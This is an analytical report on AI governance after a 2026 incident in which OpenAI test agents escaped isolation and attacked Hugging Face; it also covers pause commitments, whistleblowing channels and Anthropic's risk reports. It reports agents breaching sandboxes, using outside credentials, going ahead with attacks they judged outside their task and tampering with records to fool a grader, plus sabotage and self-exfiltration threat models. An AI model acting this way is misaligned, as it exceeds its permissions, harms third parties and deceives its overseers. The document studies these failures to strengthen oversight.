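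On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and told the company, and on July 21 it disclosed its role publicly. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI recorded a shutdown of all work with the research model's family on July 23, stopped all training and use of the model itself on July 25, and found one more version still running on July 29. Even someone with full authority to stop a model cannot be sure it has stopped without a complete list of where it is running.

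### OpenAI's corrective action

In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, it says they "should have". The second wording is more useful for accountability because with it OpenAI accepts that the earlier decisions were wrong.

The company plans to centralize its incident response. Previously, its security, safety and alignment teams each handled some of the odd model behavior. A new protocol will list the behaviors that staff must escalate, such as agents crossing a security boundary or coordinating between separate runs, and assign each a severity level. It will also specify which teams must respond and who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Nobody clearly owned those last four decisions in May, June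 and early July.

Under a rule already in force, OpenAI's monitoring system pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This new rule reverses the default from June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. If the alert on July 19 had counted as most severe, the pause would have been due at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

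OpenAI is also building tools to stop all runs of a given kind at once, and to end tests automatically if paged staff do not respond. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors check the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI had them before the incident but did not run them on these tests. The estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would catch a future incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one, and the next may involve behavior they were not designed to detect.

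Some causes lay in the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents kept looking for a way to succeed when there was none. In early July, OpenAI had mainly repaired the service that the agents had broken into. It is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

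### "Rogue" agents and management's decisions

Many people, including some at AI companies, have described the agents as "rogue". In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that this label hides the role of the people who set the agents' goals and limits. They argue that investigators who start from the models' behavior risk making the company's defense for it. They count 64 days between the first warning on May 26 and the final shutdown on July 29. That is slightly harsh, since responders began stopping the hacking test on July 19, which was still 54 days after the warning.

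OpenAI's own evidence supports much of this criticism. In later experiments, the safeguards from its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. OpenAI had chosen to test without them, as developers often do when measuring a model's capabilities. That choice was defensible, but it made the sandbox and the monitoring more important, and people also chose how strong to make those. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research provides little evidence about the staff decisions of June 27 and July 5, because OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13.

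*A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes a serious case for the other side. It argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies. Ordinary software does not do what these agents did. Some reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. Some tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing.

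The July 5 response shows why the models' behavior matters. Responders treated the break-in much like any other, closed the holes they had found and let the tests resume. Agents that were still looking for a way out found another within a day or so. Someone who asked only which safeguard had failed would probably have made the same mistake.

This is a reason to study the models, but it does not excuse anyone's decision to let them keep running. An agent is not an actor in Bovens's sense, because it cannot answer to a board or a court for OpenAI's choices. By June 27, staff had seen agents cross the boundary of a test. From then on, decision-makers had to take the agents' unusual behavior into account.

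### What a stop is worth

Whoever decides whether to halt a run has to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain harm. Stopping is worthwhile when:

probability of real trouble × loss if it happens > cost of stopping

Suppose that stopping a test wastes $200,000 of computing and staff time, and that a real escape would cause $50 million of damage. The threshold is:

$200,000 ÷ $50,000,000 = 0.4%

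The company should stop the test if the chance of real trouble is above 0.4%, or 1 in 250. This assumes that stopping would prevent all of the damage. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles to 0.8%.

Now suppose that other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss and the company counts only its own share, $5 million. Its threshold rises to 4%. If the chance of trouble is 2%, the expected loss to everyone is $1 million, five times the cost of stopping. But the company counts only $100,000 of that and lets the test run. It could correct this by basing its triggers on the whole loss, and a law that makes it pay for more of the damage would give it a reason to.

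The person on call may face an even more lopsided choice. Everyone will know by morning if they halt a colleague's experiment for nothing, but if they let it run, most likely nothing will happen. A sensible policy also produces 249 needless stops for every useful one at the 0.4% threshold, where the 250 stops together cost $50 million, exactly what the useful one saves. If a company criticizes staff for needless stops, they will soon wait for a probability much higher than 0.4% before stopping anything.

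A run of false alarms can mislead people too. If 100 alerts of one kind have all been false, the rate of real trouble could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 750 false alarms in a row to show that the rate is below 0.4%. Few on-call teams would stay patient that long, which is one reason to set the threshold in advance.

The company can also make stopping cheaper. If a half-hour pause costs $5,000, it is worthwhile even if there is only a 0.01% chance that the danger is real, as long as someone uses the time to investigate and can extend the pause. This is the attraction of OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which requires the engineer to judge only whether they can rule out the danger.

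Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If stopping the test on June 27 would have cost $200,000, avoiding that bill alone would have justified stopping if the probability of an attack was at least 1.3% to 5%, depending on the size of the bill. This leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, the delays to OpenAI's research and the investigations by state attorneys general. Agents were already moving through a network they were supposed to be isolated from, so the probability was very likely high enough, though this is easier to see now than it was that day.

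### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Stopping one test disrupts a company less than stopping the development of its next model. Anthropic once had a trigger for stopping development too. Its 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this commitment. Semafor described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

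Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the decision. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so a warning from one company was less likely to lead governments to act. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report in which the highest level of security for model weights is described as "currently not possible".

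The policy itself adds that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that situation, Anthropic promises to match their safety or wait until it can. Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards or if Anthropic cannot tell how good a rival's safeguards are, and both conditions seem likely in a close race. In April, Anthropic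 (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate, so pausing is now mostly optional.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In its defense, Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons. It could instead have kept its promise to pause and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected this because it would undermine the purpose of the policy. Still, a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies even when pausing would hurt the company and rivals are not pausing. Anthropic gave up the promise under those conditions, which were foreseeable.

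### The pauses of 2026

Companies have nevertheless paused some of their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and that run was still on hold in late August. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

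A second reason was Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack. Early tests suggested that it might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. On August 7, after determining that this was possible, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools and slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over hacking ability.

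Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. This makes sense, but someone has to judge how much time is enough, and at OpenAI that is largely the company itself.

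Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without an incident prompting it. Its chief executive announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that gives the reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. The passage describes six weeks as very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

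Amodei also announced a small automatic rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, though Anthropic decides which models the rule covers.

These pauses suggest that companies will sometimes slow down without a binding promise, but they are weaker evidence that discretion is enough. OpenAI's main pause followed an attack on another company, and staff had earlier used their discretion to continue on June 27 and July 7. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed temporary changes of pace but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Fortune, 2026).

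Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a more basic objection to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei partly agrees that companies should not decide alone, since his November essay also proposes legislation with outside testing, audits and limits on speed.

### Automatic triggers or discretion?

Set out as premises, the case for automatic triggers is:

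1. Some findings make serious harm likely enough that stopping is worth the cost.
2. People who receive such a finding during a run will sometimes wrongly let it continue.
3. A company can describe many of these findings in advance, clearly enough for staff to recognize them.
4. Stopping every time one occurs does more good than harm.
5. The company will keep to the rule when it becomes expensive.
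6. So the company should make stopping automatic for these findings.

The first premise follows from the stopping calculation whenever the possible loss is large. The events of June 27 support the second premise, but they are a single case viewed in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its on-call staff have correctly let a run continue. Records of decisions to continue would help outsiders find out.

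The third premise holds for some findings but not others. Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It is much easier to tell whether an agent in an isolated test has reached the internet. A rule triggered by internet access also works without anyone predicting how the agent will get it. In May, such a rule would have been enough, without a separate one about message boards. Some dangers will not fit any written condition, so staff also need the authority to stop a run because something looks wrong.

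For a single test, the fourth premise is easy to accept, since the test can usually run again next week. But if there are too many stops, staff might start to classify alerts as minor to avoid another stop, so someone should regularly check a sample of the alerts that did not lead to one.

The premise is more doubtful for a pause in developing a whole model, where Anthropic's point about competitors has some force. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause may prevent little harm. But the argument does not cover harm caused by a company's own testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such tests, and a stop would have prevented that attack whatever other companies were doing.

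The fifth premise is the weakest for large pauses. A company that writes its own trigger can also remove it, as Anthropic did. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. The company could make its promises firmer by applying any looser rule only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. Executives could still correct a bad rule, but they couldn't loosen it to get a particular model past it.

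Automatic stops make most sense for individual runs, where the condition is easy to observe and a mistake does little harm. A person should decide whether to restart, based on evidence that the cause is gone. Decisions to pause a whole model will need more judgment, but the company can still commit in advance to who will decide and what evidence they need. When Anthropic announced its delay, it gave a minimum length and two goals, but no measure of success for either goal. If it published the security tests and alignment evidence it requires before pretraining, outsiders could tell in January whether it had met its own standard.

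## Raising concerns inside the company

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported the exchange on September 29, 2026. In Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a partial reprint, the employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

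OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

The e-mails are good evidence that executives heard a specific warning and replied with a schedule. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not run its best monitors on the hacking tests, which matches the warning. But the employees wrote months before the attack, so they may have had other tests in mind, and more monitoring might not have stopped the agents. Reporters also have more reason to write about warnings that came true. Outsiders do not know how many other warnings the executives received, and neglecting two out of two would be worse than neglecting two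 out of fifty.

### What staff notice and monitors miss

Monitoring software looks for events that someone defined in advance, such as an agent reaching the internet, and it cannot raise an alert if nobody switched it on. Staff can report a test that ran without monitoring, and they also see how colleagues make decisions. They may know that a ten-day test ended after two days, or that the one person with doubts was not at the meeting. Internal auditors might find such things later, but they usually check a sample of cases, often after the release.

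Most problems should go to a manager first. This ordinary escalation is fast because the manager knows the work and may be able to fix the problem that day. It works badly when the manager made the decision in question or would suffer from a delay. A protected internal channel takes the concern to someone outside that chain of command, under rules on confidentiality and retaliation. Disclosure outside the company takes it to a regulator or another authority, or to a journalist, which usually carries much less legal protection. An authority may be able to demand answers, but it will probably know less about the technology. The two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives, but this was still ordinary escalation because those executives also wanted the models released on time.

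Reporting concerns internally can expose employees to retaliation. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had first reported internally. People who had done so also made up 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who did not. The figures cover different sets of cases, so this is only a rough guide, but a higher rate makes sense because a company cannot punish a whistleblower it does not know about.

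### The parts of a working channel

Anonymity is the most direct protection. OpenAI introduced an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, and its compliance team can use the line to question someone who reports a concern without learning who they are (OpenAI, 2026). The content of a report can still reveal its author. If only three people saw a test result, readers of a complaint about it can narrow the author down to those three. The recipient can make this less likely by requesting the records of several tests at once, or by asking internal audit to include the subject in a routine review.

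The person who receives a concern should be outside the reporting line and should have no bonus or promotion that depends on the release. Company lawyers are an awkward choice because they must act in the company's interest, not the employee's. The recipient also needs technical help from someone who did not work on the disputed safeguard.

The deadline for replying to a concern should take account of the release date. A 30-day deadline is of little use if the model is due for release in a week. A company could require the recipient either to reply before the release or to tell whoever approves it that the concern is still open.

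A route to the board matters most when a concern involves senior executives, but access alone may achieve little. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, five people familiar with the matter say that staff took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and its board. The concerns began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the program working. One of the sources said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. A board can answer each serious concern in writing so that staff don't have to guess at its response.

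Retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and such uncertainty can discourage other staff from speaking up. A company could reduce the doubt by having someone independent review any dismissal, demotion or pay cut in the year after an employee is known to have made a report.

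Finally, the channel needs a record of what the recipient checked, what the company did and why. With such a record, OpenAI's board could find out what executives did about the two e-mails without relying on anyone's memory. AIWI also wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A contract can undermine even a good channel for raising concerns. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticize the company) or lose equity they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI backed down and, The Information reports, removed the policy.

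In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said staff could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and that it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

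OpenAI had opened its anonymous Integrity Line a month before the dispute became public. Staff could report a problem in confidence while they worked there, but they risked losing a large part of their savings if they criticized the company after leaving.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, limits such contracts and sets minimum rules for internal channels. Its strongest protections are for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model.

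A frontier developer may not stop covered employees from reporting a breach of the law's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists, and may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

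The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report these problems anonymously inside the company. They have to:

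- update the person every month on the investigation and any action
- share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses

If a dispute over retaliation reaches court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps when the reason for a dismissal is uncertain, as it was in the January dismissal at OpenAI. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports it has reviewed.

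LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, finds several weaknesses in the law. "Covered employee" could mean a few safety specialists or everyone who works on information security. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to attack models in tests. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, though a lawsuit could cost it much more. An employee acting in good faith may use the anonymous channel, but only those with reasonable cause are protected from retaliation. A company could therefore legally fire someone for reporting an honest but poorly supported worry if their name gets out.

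### Europe and the federal proposals

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, according to the European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The report must concern a possible breach of EU law, but the person is protected even if it is unclear how the law should be read. The directive protects people who go public only in limited cases, such as when an earlier report did not lead to action in time or when there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

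The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them that August. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger broke no law and would cause fewer than 50 casualties. The amendment would also protect contractors.

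*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

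| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and, under a separate process, any good-faith concern about AI safety | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct. |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient | The compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer |
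| Route to the board | The compliance team may pass a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. | The board gets quarterly updates, under the 2026 scaling policy. |
| Checks on the channel | None described | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI accepts a wider range of concerns than Anthropic and sends them to a more independent recipient. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer both received concerns and approved releases, so an employee who thought a release broke the policy might be reporting it to someone who had approved it. Anthropic's advantage is that it promises to check whether its reporting channel works.

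AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, but found no appeal process and no commitment to the monthly updates and quarterly reports that California requires. OpenAI may provide these without having written them into the policy. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, and its leader, Koch, also co-wrote the article on the federal bills. But AIWI credits companies when they improve, and anyone can check its main criticisms against the published policy.

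### When no one has broken a rule

Suppose a tester disagrees with the entry for serious misuse in the company's risk register. The entry gives a residual rate of 0.08 successes a year, based on the assumption that skilled attackers evade the filters no more often than other people. The tester believes the few attackers capable of serious misuse would evade them half the time, which would raise the rate to 0.5. The chance of at least one success in a year would then be about 39%, above the company's limit of 10%. The risk owner has heard the argument and disagrees. An executive properly accepted the risk, so nobody has broken a law or a policy, and the tester may be wrong.

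At OpenAI, the tester could report this as a safety concern, since the company's examples of such concerns include insufficient mitigations for known risks. The compliance team would then consult experts and ask whether the right people had decided "based on sufficient information." If the executive never heard about the disagreement, the concern should get another review. If the executive did hear about it, the team could close the case without anyone finding out whose estimate is better. OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation.

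Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of its safety commitments. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page also describes a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest improvements. The tester's doubts would seem to belong in the forum, but Anthropic describes only the channel for violations as anonymous.

Legal protection for a tester who raises a concern would vary. In California, a covered employee might be protected if the concern involved a biological weapon that could injure 60 people. A concern about a cyberattack directed by a person would not qualify, even if the attack caused $2 billion in damage. In Europe, protection would depend on whether the concern involved a possible breach of EU law. Grassley's bill fits the case best, because the tester would need only a reasonable belief that there was a substantial and specific danger.

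A better internal process would put the disagreement to a test. The recipient could choose a reviewer from outside the owner's team and have both sides agree beforehand on what would settle the dispute. For instance, the company could hire skilled attackers to make 100 attempts to get past both filters. The register implies that about 8 would succeed, whereas the tester expects about 50. The executive would then decide again and record the reasons. If there was no time for the test, the executive would have to accept or refuse the risk knowing both estimates. The board would hear about any unresolved dispute in which either estimate exceeded the company's limit. The tester would receive an answer in each case but could not veto the executive's decision.

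### False alarms and secrets

A channel that accepts disagreements as well as violations will attract more mistaken reports, and some staff may use it to reopen arguments they have lost. But a report costs much less than a stop because work can continue during the review. If each review costs $2,000, reviewing 100 reports costs $200,000, as much as one needless stop in the earlier example. The recipient can quickly close a repeated complaint that contains no new evidence. OpenAI withholds protection from people who knowingly make false reports, which is reasonable as long as the company does not treat mistakes as lies.

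Confidentiality can make an investigation less fair to the person accused, who may be unable to answer a complaint without knowing its details. This is a small problem when the dispute is over an estimate, because the reviewer can give the estimate's owner the technical argument without naming the person who made it.

The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also lobbied against whistleblower laws on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53. The worry about secrets has some basis. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

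But an internal channel keeps the information inside the company, and SB 53 protects reports to officials, not to the public. The law exempts employees' reports from California's public records rules and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Employees can also explain many concerns while revealing few secrets. The tester would not need to hand over the filters or the model's weights to tell an official that nobody had tried the filters against skilled attackers.

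## What a residual-risk report should contain

If an executive accepts a risk over a tester's objection, people who later rely on that decision need to know about the objection. Whether they find out depends on what the company writes down and who it writes for. AI developers write at least five kinds of document about the risks of their models.

| Document | What it covers | Main readers | The decision it serves |
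|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model, with its tests and safeguards, at release | Customers, researchers and journalists | Whether and how to use the model |
| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting | Whoever must approve that use | Whether to approve it |
| Risk report | The risks of all the company's important models on a given date | Executives, directors, staff, outside reviewers and the public | Whether to keep developing and deploying them |
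| Incident report | Something that went wrong, and why | The people affected, regulators and other developers | What to repair, and whether to restart |
| Board paper | A choice for the directors, usually in a few pages | The directors | Whether to approve, delay or ask for more evidence |

The categories overlap. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes reports on odd behavior, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which includes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

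Anthropic's risk reports grew out of the "affirmative case", a kind of safety case that its earlier policy required once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run, written before the requirement applied. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the judgment was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

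### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires the company to publish each risk report within 30 days of the date the report covers. The report must cover every public model and any internal model that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those already covered. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence about its models, the safeguards and how well they work, and the absolute risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the last report.

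The company's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make the final decision on any related development or release. They don't have to send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have made that decision. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on marginal risk. This exception is sensible because executives can easily persuade themselves that a competitor would do the same harm anyway.

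Anthropic may redact text to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. It promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions, so some of them could object if the public version were misleading. Commercial redactions are especially hard for outsiders to judge, because details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to competitors but also essential to the argument that the model has no hidden goals.

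Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. But the Trust can ask for a review of any report. It must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. In a full review, the reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

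### One risk in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was published on August 14 and describes the company's models as of July 15. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three.

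**The threat.** An organization might rely so heavily on an AI model, and give it so much access, that the model's sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. AI companies are the most immediate concern because their models help build and test the next ones. Anthropic's February report lists eight ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data and a model copying itself out of the company and running on its own.

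A residual-risk report should describe the company's safeguards. Anthropic, for example, uses software to monitor what its models do, runs them in sandboxes, reviews changes to its code and blocks some dangerous actions automatically.

**The evidence.** The argument has eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that any model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior in general without the company knowing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the judgment that such misalignment is very unlikely.

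Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for that judgment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". That conclusion follows only if the four are reasonably independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each line of evidence alone would halve the odds. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If they all share one weakness, such as a reliance on tests that models can recognize, the odds might fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

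**The rating.** Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. In a later system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

The pilot report of 2025 rated the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". For a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk had risen within the same category, and without numbers readers cannot tell by how much. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5, which had rated the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. Readers might have noticed the mismatch more easily if the ratings had been two numbers that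 differed tenfold.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

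On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reused the August rating of low for a new release, before the reviews appeared on October 20 and November 5. An outside review published two months after a report can still improve the next report, but it is too late for releases in between.

### How much "low" means for Claude Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as low.

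The most direct evidence comes from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Evidence from earlier Claude models points the same way. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about. The unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October had minimal real-world effects.

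Before the release, METR (2026) tested the model's ability to do AI research and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate it. This limits one way misalignment could become dangerous, but it is not evidence about the model's goals. METR also found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. A more capable model with the same tendency to misbehave is more dangerous, so the risk can rise even if the rate of misbehavior in the sandbox stays the same.

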